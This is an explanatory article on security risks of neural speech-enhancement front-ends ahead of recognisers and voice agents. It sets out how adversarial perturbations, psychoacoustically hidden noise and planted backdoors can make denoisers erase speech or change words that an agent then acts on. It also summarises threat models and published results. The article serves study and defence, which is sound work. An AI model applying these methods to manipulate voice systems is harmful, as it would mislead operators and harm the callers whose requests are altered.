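# Security risks of speech enhancement placed before speech recognition and voice assistants

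## What does a speech enhancement front-end do, and where is it used?

Speech enhancement tries to recover clean speech from a noisy recording. Engineers first built it for human listeners, on telephone lines and in hearing aids. Many voice systems now run it before a recogniser, the model that turns speech into text, or before a voice assistant that acts on what people say. The front-end is the processing that sound goes through before it reaches the recogniser, and a model that enhances speech there is called a denoiser. The denoiser and recogniser form a cascade, a chain in which the output of one model is the input of the next.

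A cascade gives an attacker a second target. The recogniser receives only the denoiser's output, so an attacker who can manipulate the denoiser can influence the recognised text and whatever a program does with it. Older noise filters offered little to manipulate, but neural networks have replaced many of them. Since 2022, researchers have made such networks turn speech into gibberish and output sentences that nobody spoke, and have made them fall silent by tampering with their training data. It is much less clear how far these results apply to deployed products, which depends partly on details of the front-end that differ between operators.

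### From microphone to action

Suppose a patient calls a clinic where a voice agent answers the phone. She has her phone on speaker, a television is on behind her, and she says, "Cancel my appointment on Friday."

Her microphone picks up her voice, the television, and the agent's own greeting from the phone's loudspeaker. Echo cancellation can remove the greeting because the phone has a copy of what it played, so the software can estimate how the room changed that sound and subtract the result. Noise suppression is harder because the software has no copy of the television's sound and has to separate speech from noise by their properties alone. Campbell (2026), in *LiveKit noise cancellation*, distinguishes two kinds of noise suppression product. Background noise suppression removes traffic, fans and music and keeps all speech. Voice isolation also removes other people's voices and keeps only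 the primary speaker. If the television is showing an interview, only voice isolation would remove it, but the output then depends on whether the model picks the right voice.

Voice activity detection comes next and decides whether someone is speaking. OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build voice agents, offers a simple detector based on volume. By default, it treats 500 milliseconds of silence as the end of the caller's turn and cuts off the agent's reply when the caller starts to speak. Noise that gets past the suppressor can therefore interrupt the agent mid-sentence. The opposite failure, in which the denoiser removes the patient's voice, is easier to miss. The detector would find no speech, no turn would begin, and her request would never reach the later stages.

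The recogniser turns the audio into text, and a program or a language model acts on it. A language model acts by calling tools, which are functions the developer has connected to it, such as one that deletes an entry from the clinic's calendar. If the denoiser changed "Friday" to "Monday", the text would still be a sensible request, and neither the recogniser nor the language model would have the original recording to check it against. OpenAI requires approval by default before a model uses a tool on a remote server, but that would catch the error only if the person approving knew what the patient had said.

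Some newer systems, such as OpenAI's realtime models, process audio directly instead of converting it to text first. Noise reduction, if the developer uses it, still runs before the model. A separate process produces a transcript if the developer wants one, and OpenAI advises developers to treat it as guidance rather than "precisely what the model heard". The transcript could therefore be correct even when the system's action is wrong, as a clinic might find when investigating a wrongly cancelled appointment.

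### How a denoiser estimates clean speech

The usual starting point is an additive model, which Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, write as

Y = S + N

where Y is the noisy recording, S the clean speech and N the environmental noise. All three are spectrograms. To make a spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and works out how much of each frequency every frame contains. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell, or bin, holds a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of that frequency at that moment, and its phase is the position of the wave within its cycle. Speech and noise seldom fill the same bins equally, and a denoiser exploits this.

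The additive model does not account for room reverberation. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write the input waveform as x = r ∗ (y + b), where y is clean speech, b is background noise, and r is the room's impulse response. Convolution with r (written ∗) adds up the delayed and weakened copies of a sound that arrive from the walls. Of the four denoisers they tested, only Demucs is designed to remove this reverberation as well as the noise. The other three are designed to remove the noise but keep the reverberation.

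A classical Wiener filter multiplies each bin by a gain, computed from the power of speech and noise in that bin:

G = |S|² / (|S|² + |N|²)

If the speech in a bin has magnitude 1.0 and the noise 0.5, their powers are 1.0 and 0.25, since power is magnitude squared. The gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the filter keeps 80% of the bin's magnitude. In a pause between words, the speech might drop to 0.1 while the noise stays at 0.5. The gain is then 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04, and the filter removes nearly all of the bin's magnitude. In practice, S and N are unknown, and the filter has to estimate both from the recording.

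Such filters are still in wide use. WebRTC, the open-source project behind audio and video calls in web browsers, has one in its noise suppressor (source file WebRTC's *wiener filter*, 2019). The documentation of a Rust version of that code, docs.rs' *sonora-ns 0.1.0*, describes estimating a gain for each frequency bin from the spectra of signal and noise.

The formula limits the damage the filter can do. Because the gain always lies between 0 and 1, the filter can turn a bin down but never up, and it cannot add sound where the recording has none. It also leaves the phase unchanged. The filter can still spoil speech by suppressing it as noise, but Makarov and colleagues judge traditional systems of this type "hardly expressive enough" to replace one sentence with another.

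Neural denoisers loosen these limits to different degrees. Makarov and colleagues built three of them on the same network design, so that differences between them would reflect the estimation method more than the architecture.

**Masking** is the approach closest to the Wiener filter. A network takes in the noisy spectrogram Y and outputs a mask M(Y) with one complex number per bin. The denoiser multiplies the two bin by bin to estimate the clean speech, Ŝ = M(Y) ⊙ Y, so an empty bin stays empty. In the version that Makarov and colleagues trained, the real and imaginary parts of the mask each range from −2 to 2, so a bin can grow to about 2.8 times its original magnitude and its phase can shift to any angle.

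**Direct mapping** removes that last restriction. The network computes the output spectrogram directly, Ŝ = d(Y), rather than multiplying each input bin by a mask value. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Ŝ and the true clean speech, summed over all bins. Only this training keeps the output faithful to the speaker. Masking and direct mapping together make up predictive enhancement.

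**Diffusion** is a generative method in which the model learns what clean speech is like in general, then generates speech that fits the recording. SGMSE+, the system Makarov and colleagues used, starts from the noisy spectrogram with more random noise added and works back towards clean speech in small steps (25 in their experiments). At each step, a network, which also receives the original recording, estimates which direction leads to cleaner speech. The standard procedure adds a little fresh random noise at every step, so two runs on the same recording do not give exactly the same output.

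All three are more powerful than a Wiener filter because they use more context and can produce a wider range of outputs. A Wiener filter computes its gain from the local ratio of speech to noise, while a network computes each output bin from a large stretch of the spectrogram, using patterns learned from many hours of speech (the training set here held 86 hours of clean and noisy recordings). This lets the network reconstruct a consonant masked by a slamming door, but it also means the network can produce a consonant that nobody spoke.

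Speech enhancement can change the words a recogniser outputs even without an attacker. *Noise & echo cancellation*, a documentation page from LiveKit, a platform for voice agents and calls, includes transcripts of one short clip before and after enhancement, all from the same recogniser. The recogniser transcribed part of the untreated clip as "How peaceful", but returned "Oh, please. Four." after a voice isolation model from the company Krisp had processed it. One clip doesn't show how often this happens, but this one comes from a page meant to show the product at its best.

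### Measuring the result

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Insertions can push it above 100%. LiveKit reports a WER of 117.6% for its clip without any cleaning, where the recogniser also transcribed the background conversation.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal relative to the unwanted one, in decibels. The bin with speech at 1.0 and noise at 0.5 has an SNR of about 6 dB. Research on attacks uses the term in two easily confused ways. When the unwanted signal is background noise, a high SNR means a clean recording. Makarov and colleagues also report the SNR of the noisy recording relative to the attacker's perturbation, which is a small computed change to the input. In that case, a high SNR means a quiet attack. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the recording's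 amplitude.

Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI) estimates how understandable processed speech is. It compares the loudness patterns of the processed speech and the clean original over short stretches, in separate frequency bands, and calculates how well they correlate. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis (POLQA) uses a model of human hearing to compare a recording with a reference and predict how listeners would rate its quality, from 1 for bad to somewhat under 5 for excellent.

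Both scores need a reference recording, and their meaning depends on which reference is used. Makarov and colleagues measure an attack's success by comparing the denoiser's output with the sentence the attacker wanted. They measure how noticeable the attack is by comparing the input before and after the perturbation. A high POLQA score favors the attacker in both cases. A live call has no clean reference, so an operator could not use either score this way to detect problems.

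### Front-ends in service

OpenAI's Realtime API offers optional noise reduction, which is off (`null`) by default. Developers who turn it on must choose "near_field" for close microphones such as headsets or "far_field" for laptops and conference rooms. A strength setting runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1, the most suppression. The filter processes incoming audio before it reaches voice activity detection and the model. OpenAI says it can reduce false detections of speech and improve the model's perception of the input. Whether cleaning the audio helps modern recognisers is disputed.

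Microsoft's *Voice live API reference* describes a comparable service in which developers can add a stage named "azure_deep_noise_suppression" and can also retrieve the audio after noise cancellation and voice detection. This is relevant to security because an investigator could use that recording to hear what the denoiser passed on.

For voice agents, LiveKit runs denoisers from two outside suppliers, Krisp and ai-coustics, and the developer picks one in the agent's code. The denoiser can run on the caller's device, at the point where a phone call enters the LiveKit system, or in the agent. For voice AI, Campbell recommends the agent, where the denoiser runs before voice detection, transcription and the language model. Developers can set its strength (0 to 1 for ai-coustics, 0 to 100 for Krisp's newer agent-side model, VIVA) and change it during a conversation. They can also assign different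 models to different participants.

In LiveKit, the ai-coustics enhancement model can also do the voice detection, so developers can leave out the separate detector. This saves computing but removes an independent check, so more depends on the denoiser. LiveKit also warns developers against running two enhancement models on the same audio, because the suppliers trained them on raw sound and a second pass can give unexpected results. Developers can follow that advice within their own application, but they have much less control over any processing a caller's laptop has already applied.

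Laptops often enhance speech before recognizing it. Microsoft's *Audio*, its guidance for device makers, describes the default speech enhancement that Windows provides on machines with none of their own, ahead of features such as Voice Typing and Live Captions. A manufacturer can substitute another pipeline if it includes at least noise suppression and echo cancellation. An application can bypass the enhancement by requesting a raw stream, as Microsoft's *Audio Signal Processing Modes* explains, but not all audio drivers have to support this option.

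Operating systems and meeting software enhance speech on calls. In January 2024 Microsoft extended Voice Clarity beyond its own Surface devices. The feature uses small AI models to cancel echo, suppress noise and reduce reverberation, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26040 (Canary Channel)*. It is on by default for applications that use the communications mode, such as WhatsApp, unless the device maker supplies its own processing for that mode. Microsoft Teams also has neural noise suppression on by default for most customers, Endicott reported in *Microsoft Teams can now suppress background noise using machine learning*. If the other party on such a call is a voice agent, it receives sound that a neural network on the caller's side has already altered.

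For calls, Android recommends an echo canceller, and device makers choose which other effects to apply. For audio sent to a speech recogniser, Android's *5.4. Audio Recording* requires device makers to disable noise reduction by default. One reason may be that recognisers rely on features of speech that do not always match what sounds good to people, according to Microsoft's guidance.

Web browsers can suppress noise in sound before a web page's code receives it, according to MDN's *MediaStreamTrack*. A test in Mozilla's Firefox source code checks that echo cancellation, noise suppression and automatic gain control are all on by default and that a page can switch them off. Defaults vary between browsers and devices, and Mozilla has told developers never to rely on them.

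| Front-end | Who controls it | Default and off switch | Are the denoiser's weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | Application developer | Off; null switches it off again | No model named, none offered for download |
| Microsoft Voice Live API | Application developer | Optional | Runs as a cloud service; none offered |
| LiveKit voice agents | Application developer | Absent until the developer adds it | Commercial models; some Krisp files go to users' devices |
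| Windows speech input | Device maker, otherwise Microsoft | On; applications can request raw sound | Comes with Windows or the device; none offered separately |
| Android voice recognition | Device maker | Off | Depends on the device |
| Firefox | Web page, within the browser's limits | On; the page can switch it off | WebRTC's code is public; its Wiener filter is not a neural network |

The last column matters because an attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute a perturbation for it directly. Some models are neither public nor fully secret. Krisp's model is a commercial product, but anyone with the app has a copy in some form, because Krisp's browser software downloads the model files when it runs and its package for React Native, a toolkit for mobile apps, includes them. VIVA runs only in the agent, so a copy taken from a phone would not be the model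 that a LiveKit agent uses for voice isolation.

Researchers have mostly worked with models that anyone can download. Schwarzer and colleagues studied four with public weights (Demucs, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet), and they argue that many systems under development for telephony and radio rely on open models like these. None of the operators in the table names any of the four as its denoiser, so these models are not known to be used in the best-documented products.

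### High-stakes uses

Schwarzer and colleagues list videoconferencing and speech recognition as existing uses of speech enhancement, and hearing aids as a potential future use. They say researchers are actively studying neural enhancement for mobile telephony, emergency responder radio and air traffic control radio. Their warning about safety-critical applications is therefore mainly about systems that someone might build with open models.

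In a hearing aid or on a radio channel, the cleaned speech goes to a person. A pilot who hears gibberish will ask the controller to repeat the clearance, so a plausible but wrong altitude or a missing call is more dangerous. In medical dictation, the cleaned speech would go to a recogniser, and a wrong drug name or dose could enter a patient's record in a well-formed sentence. Doctors already dictate to recognisers, but this does not mean that a given product uses a neural denoiser first.

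## Why can a noise-removing stage be attacked, and by whom?

A denoiser removes unwanted sounds such as traffic and television, but it may not remove an attacker's sound. Schwarzer and colleagues raise the objection that it would remove both, then test that objection. The objection fails because a denoiser has no general rule for separating speech from everything else. It is trained on examples of speech mixed with noise, and it learns to remove sounds like the noise in those examples. An attacker who has the model can search for a sound that it handles badly. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input computed to make a model give a wrong output.

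Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure, because denoisers often cope with unfamiliar natural noise. *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems* (2023) compared several neural denoisers on noises, rooms and speech absent from their training data. After training on four noise databases, the denoisers lost little quality on new noises but more on new speech. Some models are more sensitive. In *Noise-aware Speech Enhancement using Diffusion Probabilistic Model* (2023), the diffusion system SGMSE+ scored far worse on helicopter noise, a crying baby and a crowd than on its usual test set. But such a low quality score usually means that the speech is noisy or distorted, not that it has become a different sentence.

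Research on images separates the two explanations better. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) tested denoisers trained to remove random noise from pictures. The attack adjusted that noise slightly while keeping its level and distribution the same. The noise still looked random, but the denoisers no longer removed it properly. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), denoisers left in some of the noise computed to attack them and added artifacts. Noise that looks much like the training noise can therefore still defeat a model if its many small values line up with the model's weights.

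### A toy example

The denoiser in this example is a toy with invented numbers, far simpler than any real one. To decide how much of one frequency bin to keep, it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.8 or −0.8 and adds up the results to get a score. A sigmoid function turns the score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

mask = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the bin contains speech and the score is 4. The mask is then 0.98, so the denoiser keeps nearly all of the bin. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and together they lower it by 8, to −4. The mask falls to 0.02, which makes the bin about 35 dB quieter. If the inputs have a typical amplitude of 0.3, the perturbation is about 30 dB below the signal.

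Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.25, which leaves the mask between 0.97 and 0.99. Random noise would have to be about 32 times stronger, roughly as loud as the signal itself, to routinely move the score by 8. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and one second of speech usually has 16,000 samples. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the attack would only lower the score to 3.2 and the mask to 0.96.

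The reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also tested whether training on random noise protects a model, a question close to whether a denoiser's training should protect it. A network that recognized handwritten digits misread 89.4% of images that carried a computed perturbation. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on computed perturbations reduced this to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a network learns little about that direction from it.

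*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a real network's response can be considerably nonlinear even within a small perturbation, and more so along the attacker's direction than along random ones. This contradicts an assumption made by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The toy weighted-sum example shows that many tiny changes can be enough, but it is a poor guide to how a particular denoiser will respond.

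### Aiming at the denoiser or at the whole cascade

Call the denoiser g, the recogniser f, the recording x and the perturbation δ. The text that comes out of the cascade is

f(g(x + δ))

An attacker can target the denoiser g alone, looking for a δ that makes its output unintelligible or close to a recording of some other sentence. This requires no knowledge of the recogniser. If the denoiser outputs a clear recording of the wrong sentence, any competent recogniser will transcribe that sentence, and a person who listens to the cleaned audio will hear it too.

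The alternative is to aim at g and f together. The goal is then a text, and the attacker needs to know how a change to the recording affects the recogniser's output after passing through the denoiser. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer. If L is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the text gets closer to what the attacker wants, then

∂L/∂δ = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂g · ∂g/∂δ

Suppose a small increase in one input sample raises one value in the denoiser's output by three times as much, and L falls by 2 for each unit that value rises. Along this path, L falls by 6 for each unit the input sample rises. The chain rule adds up such products over all paths through both networks.

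Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used this method on the recogniser Kaldi. They carried the calculation back to the raw audio, through the steps that prepare sound for Kaldi's neural network. This worked because every step was differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input has a calculable effect on its output. Neural denoisers generally have the same property, since engineers need it to train them. Makarov and colleagues computed gradients even through all 25 steps of their diffusion model by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, which roughly doubled the computation.

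A joint attack succeeds if the recogniser transcribes the cleaned audio as the attacker's sentence, even if the audio doesn't sound like that sentence to a person. An investigator who plays back the denoiser's output might therefore hear nothing wrong. However, the attacker needs gradients for both the denoiser and the recogniser, and a perturbation fitted to one recogniser may fail if the operator switches to another.

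Some attackers target only the recogniser and ignore the denoiser. Dong, Yan and Wang (2022) expected enhancement to erase the perturbations such attackers add, so in *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement* they targeted the denoiser instead. A perturbation is much harder to erase when the attacker has planned for the denoiser. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) lists learned enhancement among the preprocessing defences that can fail once attackers "explicitly account for them". Security researchers call an attack computed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

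### Computing the perturbation

In the toy example, the attacker could find the right direction by looking at the weights. For a real network, the attacker computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each input value would affect the loss. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but an attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the input.

The quickest method takes a single step of fixed size against the sign of each gradient value, just as in the toy example. Because a real network's response bends, that direction soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard strong attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

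δ ← Π(δ − η∇L(δ))

Here ∇L is the gradient, η sets the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings δ back within the attacker's chosen limit. When the limit is on total energy, the attacker does this by multiplying every value in δ by the same factor. If the limit is 10 and a step has taken the size of δ to 12.5, the factor is 10/12.5 = 0.8, and the next step starts from the scaled δ. Makarov and colleagues took 150 steps per recording, and Schwarzer and colleagues took between 5,000 and 20,000, depending on the denoiser.

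A search like this could get stuck on a weak perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on image classifiers by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. They found different perturbations, but nearly all did about the same amount of damage. So an attacker who has the gradients doesn't need a lucky starting point, at least on networks like those. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried the single-step method and a variant of another approach on speech denoisers, and both did worse than projected gradient descent.

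An attacker has to choose the loss more carefully for sound than for images, because delaying speech by a few milliseconds produces a large squared error but leaves every word intelligible. When Schwarzer and colleagues used squared error to push the output away from the clean speech, the attack often only stopped the denoiser from removing the background noise. They then tried neural networks that rate speech quality, but the attack made the denoiser produce noise that those networks rated incorrectly. The intelligibility score STOI worked better. Squared error is less of a problem when the attacker wants a particular sentence, as in the experiments by Makarov and colleagues, because an output that matches the target recording value for value also contains its words.

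### Hiding the perturbation

Attacks on images usually limit how far any single pixel may change, but this rule works poorly for sound. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that it spreads a small amount of noise evenly over the whole recording. A loud vowel would cover that noise, but a listener could hear it in a pause between words. For the same reason, a perturbation that is 30 dB quieter than the speech on average may still be audible.

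Psychoacoustic masking gives a better limit on the perturbation. A loud sound hides quieter sounds near it in pitch and time. Schönherr and colleagues give the example of a 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz. While it plays, sounds at nearby frequencies must be much louder than usual for a listener to notice them. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear. An attacker can use the MP3 model to calculate a masking threshold for every bin of the spectrogram and keep the perturbation below it.

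Studies differ in how strictly they enforce this limit. After each step, Schwarzer and colleagues project the perturbation back to the threshold by reducing its strength in any bin that exceeds it, without changing its phase. They set the threshold 12 dB lower, at about a quarter of the amplitude, because listeners in earlier studies had still noticed perturbations at the original level. They also account for masking just before and after a loud sound. Makarov and colleagues use a softer limit. They multiply the gradient in each bin by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the perturbation nears the threshold, and they cap the total energy separately. A tolerance setting lets the perturbation exceed the threshold, by up to 40 dB in some runs. At a tolerance of 20 dB, it can reach ten times the threshold amplitude before the multiplier falls to zero, so an attack with "psychoacoustic hiding"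 can be clearly audible.

Background noise in a recording raises the masking threshold, so a larger perturbation can go unheard. Perturbations are therefore easiest to hide in the noisy places where people most need a denoiser.

### Earlier attacks on preprocessing

Attacks on the processing ahead of a recogniser predate attacks on neural denoisers. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) made sounds that people were meant to hear as noise but that recognisers transcribed as commands such as "open the door". In most attacks on denoisers, people instead hear ordinary speech while the machine receives something else.

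Their main target was feature extraction, which condenses sound into a short list of numbers for the recogniser. A common method cuts the recording into windows of about 20 milliseconds, measures the strength of each frequency, and groups the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. This method discards phase. For example, a frequency bin with the value 3 + 4i has magnitude √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it gives the recogniser the same input as a bin with the value 5. Many different waveforms therefore produce nearly the same features, and some of them sound like noise to a person.

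One of their techniques relied on noise removal. They covered the command with loud tones above the pitch range of speech. People would hear the tones, but a filter ahead of the recogniser removed them and passed on the command.

The attack succeeded against all ten speech recognisers and both speaker identification systems tested. Seven of these 12 models were proprietary, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The researchers used no information about any model's internals. Their reported 100% success rate means that they found at least one distorted version of every test phrase that the model still handled correctly, not that every distorted version worked. They also tested seven of the recognisers on recordings played through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its samples, and the other six transcribed 20 of 24, although one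 of them, a version of Kaldi, needed samples that were less distorted than the first set. The claim that people could not understand the commands has weaker support, because the researchers based it on published work on hearing and ran no listening study.

These results do not show that denoisers are vulnerable, because feature extraction is a different operation from enhancement. Enhancement turns sound into cleaner sound that a person can listen to, while feature extraction turns it into numbers for a model. In its classical form, feature extraction follows a fixed formula that many products share, which helps explain how one black-box method could work on 12 models. A neural denoiser's behavior depends on weights that differ from product to product, and most attacks on denoisers have needed access to those weights.

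Older papers often use "preprocessing" for both noise removal and feature extraction. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security research survey), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted attacks by the part of the voice system they exploit, from the air between speaker and microphone to the language model. They treated preprocessing, including denoising with Wiener filters and similar methods, as a separate target, but all the preprocessing attacks they listed work through feature extraction. Another 2021 survey, also titled *SoK*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, came closer to later research by warning that an attacker who controlled the preprocessing could corrupt the speech it was supposed to preserve. A year later, Dong and colleagues published what Schwarzer and colleagues describe as the first attack on speech enhancement networks.

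### Who could mount an attack

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) compares attacks mainly by what the attacker knows, how the attack reaches the system, and how widely it works. Similar distinctions apply to attacks on denoisers.

| Dimension | Case | What it means for the attacker |
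|---|---|---|
| Aim | Denial of service | Any unintelligible or missing output will do (an untargeted attack) |
| Aim | Chosen words | The output has to contain a particular sentence (a targeted attack) |
| Aim | Protecting one's own speech | An eavesdropper's denoiser should put out silence, gibberish or a warning |
| Knowledge | White-box | Has the model's parameters and can compute gradients |
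| Knowledge | Black-box | Can at most submit sound and observe the result |
| Knowledge | Transfer | Computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another |
| Entry point | File | Changes a recording before someone uploads it |
| Entry point | Call | Adds sound on the line, where compression may alter it |
| Entry point | Room | Plays sound over the air, where echoes and the microphone alter it |
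| Entry point | Training data | Plants hidden behavior before anyone installs the model |
| Speech known in advance | Yes | Can fit the perturbation to the exact recording |
| Speech known in advance | No | Needs one perturbation that works on whatever people say |

An attacker seeking denial of service could try to make an evacuation order unintelligible on an emergency radio channel that uses a neural denoiser. Schwarzer and colleagues argue that such channels carry many standard phrases, so an attacker would need to prepare for only a few of them. This argument fits recorded announcements, which are the same every time, better than live ones, because a perturbation depends on the waveform and two people saying "evacuate the building" produce different waveforms.

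An attacker who wants the system to output specific words could try to change the clinic patient's cancellation from Friday to Monday. This is harder than denial of service because the output has to match one particular sentence, while many different bad outputs can cause denial of service.

People who want to protect their own speech are attackers only in the technical sense. Dong and colleagues imagine a phone app that secretly records its user and sends the sound to someone who enhances and transcribes it. The phone would add a perturbation that makes the enhancement erase the words or replace them with a warning. The user has the advantage of access to the original recording, but is unlikely to know which denoiser the eavesdropper runs. Dong and colleagues report that perturbations transferred poorly between the two denoisers they tried. They consider this useful because a friendly organization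 could still enhance the speech with a different model. For the user it is mostly a problem, because the eavesdropper could also choose a different model. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would have to work against unknown denoisers.

Most studies assume white-box access. *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack on recognisers, justifies this assumption by citing the wide availability of open models, as Schwarzer and colleagues do for denoisers. The argument is weaker for commercial services that keep their weights private. Chen and colleagues also describe a gray-box attacker, who knows some modules but not others. This could easily happen in a cascade, for example when an operator puts an open denoiser in front of a secret recogniser. Targeting the denoiser alone would suit such an attacker. Black-box attackers differ in what they can observe. Someone who phones a voice agent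 hears only its replies, but anyone with a developer account for Microsoft's Voice Live API could submit audio and retrieve the cleaned version.

The entry point determines how much of the perturbation reaches the denoiser. A file can carry every sample unchanged, while a call or playback in a room alters the sound first. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need a perturbation. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) planted a backdoor that is triggered by ordinary clean speech in enhancement models. In 2021, Chang and colleagues knew of no poisoning attacks on voice systems, but they expected them.

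The hardest requirement to meet may be knowing the speech in advance. Schwarzer and colleagues spent about an hour of computing on a high-end graphics processor for each recording of at most ten seconds, so nobody could run their attack on a live conversation. To get around this, they write, an attacker could learn the speech beforehand, delay the audio long enough to compute on it, or find a universal perturbation, which works on any speech. Their own universal perturbations did only minor damage to denoisers when kept inaudible. Recognisers appear easier to attack without knowing the speech. *GhostPrefix* uses a short sound, which an attacker can disguise as something like a notification tone or a car horn, to change a transcript regardless of who speaks, what they say or when they start.

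## Can hidden noise make a denoiser destroy speech?

The first attack on speech enhancement networks was a privacy tool that Dong and colleagues designed against eavesdropping phone apps. In the journal version of that work, *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System* (2023), Dong, Yan and Wang wrote that voice assistants listen constantly for their wake word, and that apps soon recommend whatever people have been talking about. They offered no evidence that apps eavesdrop this way, but their experiment does not depend on that claim.

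The researchers attacked two denoisers, MetricGAN+ and the older SEGAN. They searched for a perturbation that would make the denoiser's output as close as possible to a silent recording. The test recordings combined speech with noise from places such as a subway station, a bus and a town square, at background SNRs from −8 to 8 dB. At −8 dB, the noise has about six times the power of the speech. A separate recogniser then transcribed the denoiser's output.

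WER reached 89.0% and stayed high at every level of background noise. This figure compares two transcripts of the same denoised recording, one with the attack and one without, so it leaves out errors the recogniser would have made anyway. When WER was measured against the words people actually spoke, one version of the attack raised it by 58 percentage points on MetricGAN+ and 53 on SEGAN. A single-step search had a weak effect, and a slower optimization method that worked on MetricGAN+ stalled early on SEGAN.

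Dong and colleagues call the perturbation "almost imperceptible", but they report no listening test. They rely partly on a score, the logarithm of the change in the output divided by the logarithm of the change in the input. The highest score they report, 1.443, shows that the output changed more than the input, but not by how much. With that score, the output would change about 2.8 times as much as the input for a perturbation of size 10, and about 7.7 times as much for one of size 100.

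Schwarzer and colleagues concluded that the perturbations were probably audible. Dong and colleagues had capped them at the same level throughout the recording, which makes them easier to hear in quiet passages, and Schwarzer and colleagues could hear the noise in the one sample posted online. The recordings also had heavy background noise and no room reverberation. It was therefore unclear whether inaudible noise could make a denoiser destroy speech that people can hear clearly.

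### Attacks on four open denoisers

Schwarzer and colleagues studied this question in March 2025 and presented an extended version of the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They attacked Demucs, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet at background SNRs from −10 to 70 dB, with and without reverberation. They used the same 20 recordings of people reading English aloud for every combination of denoiser and setting. Each recording lasted ten seconds, but they cut the recordings to five seconds for MP-SENet because it uses so much memory. They computed a new perturbation for every recording, with full access to the denoiser's weights.

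Squared error was enough for Dong and colleagues because silence is a fixed target. Schwarzer and colleagues had no target, so they searched for the perturbation that gave the output the lowest STOI score relative to the clean speech. They would also have considered PESQ, a widely used measure of speech quality, but could not get a license for it. A real attacker could use PESQ without a license, so their results may understate what is possible.

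The researchers kept the perturbation 12 dB below the masking threshold. In their model of hearing, a loud sound masks quieter sounds for up to 20 milliseconds before it and up to 100 milliseconds after it, so there is almost nothing to mask the perturbation during longer pauses in a clean recording.

The damage was measured as the STOI score of the denoiser's output minus that of its input. A positive value means the denoiser made the speech more intelligible. Without an attack, the average was about +0.04. The table gives the averages under attack.

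| Denoiser | Works on | Parameters (millions) | Change in STOI, all settings | Change in STOI, 5,000 search steps in one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Waveform | 33.5 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | Spectrogram | 10.3 | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| Full-SubNet+ | Spectrogram | 8.7 | −0.49 | −0.34 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrogram | 2.3 | −1.25 | −1.26 |

In the main experiment, Schwarzer and colleagues gave every attack about an hour of computing, so attacks on slower denoisers ran fewer search steps, which could have made those denoisers look more robust. The last column shows that the order of the four denoisers stayed the same when all of them faced the same number of steps, at 30 dB with reverberation.

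STOI cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 1.08 means Demucs's output scored below −0.08 on average. STOI measures correlation, and a negative score means the output tends to be loud where the original speech was quiet. Full-SubNet+'s average fall of 0.49 could leave a score of up to 0.51, and some of its outputs remained much closer to the original speech than others.

The attack worked about as well in nearly clean recordings as in noisy ones. At 70 dB, the background noise has about one three-thousandth of the amplitude of the speech, so the speech itself has to mask the perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues could still make all four denoisers fail at this level when there was no reverberation. The speech denoisers often produced gibberish, whereas earlier attacks on image denoisers had generally produced noisier pictures that a person could still recognize.

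Three of the four denoisers output a mask, but this did not protect them, because a mask can garble a sentence by turning the wrong bins up and down.

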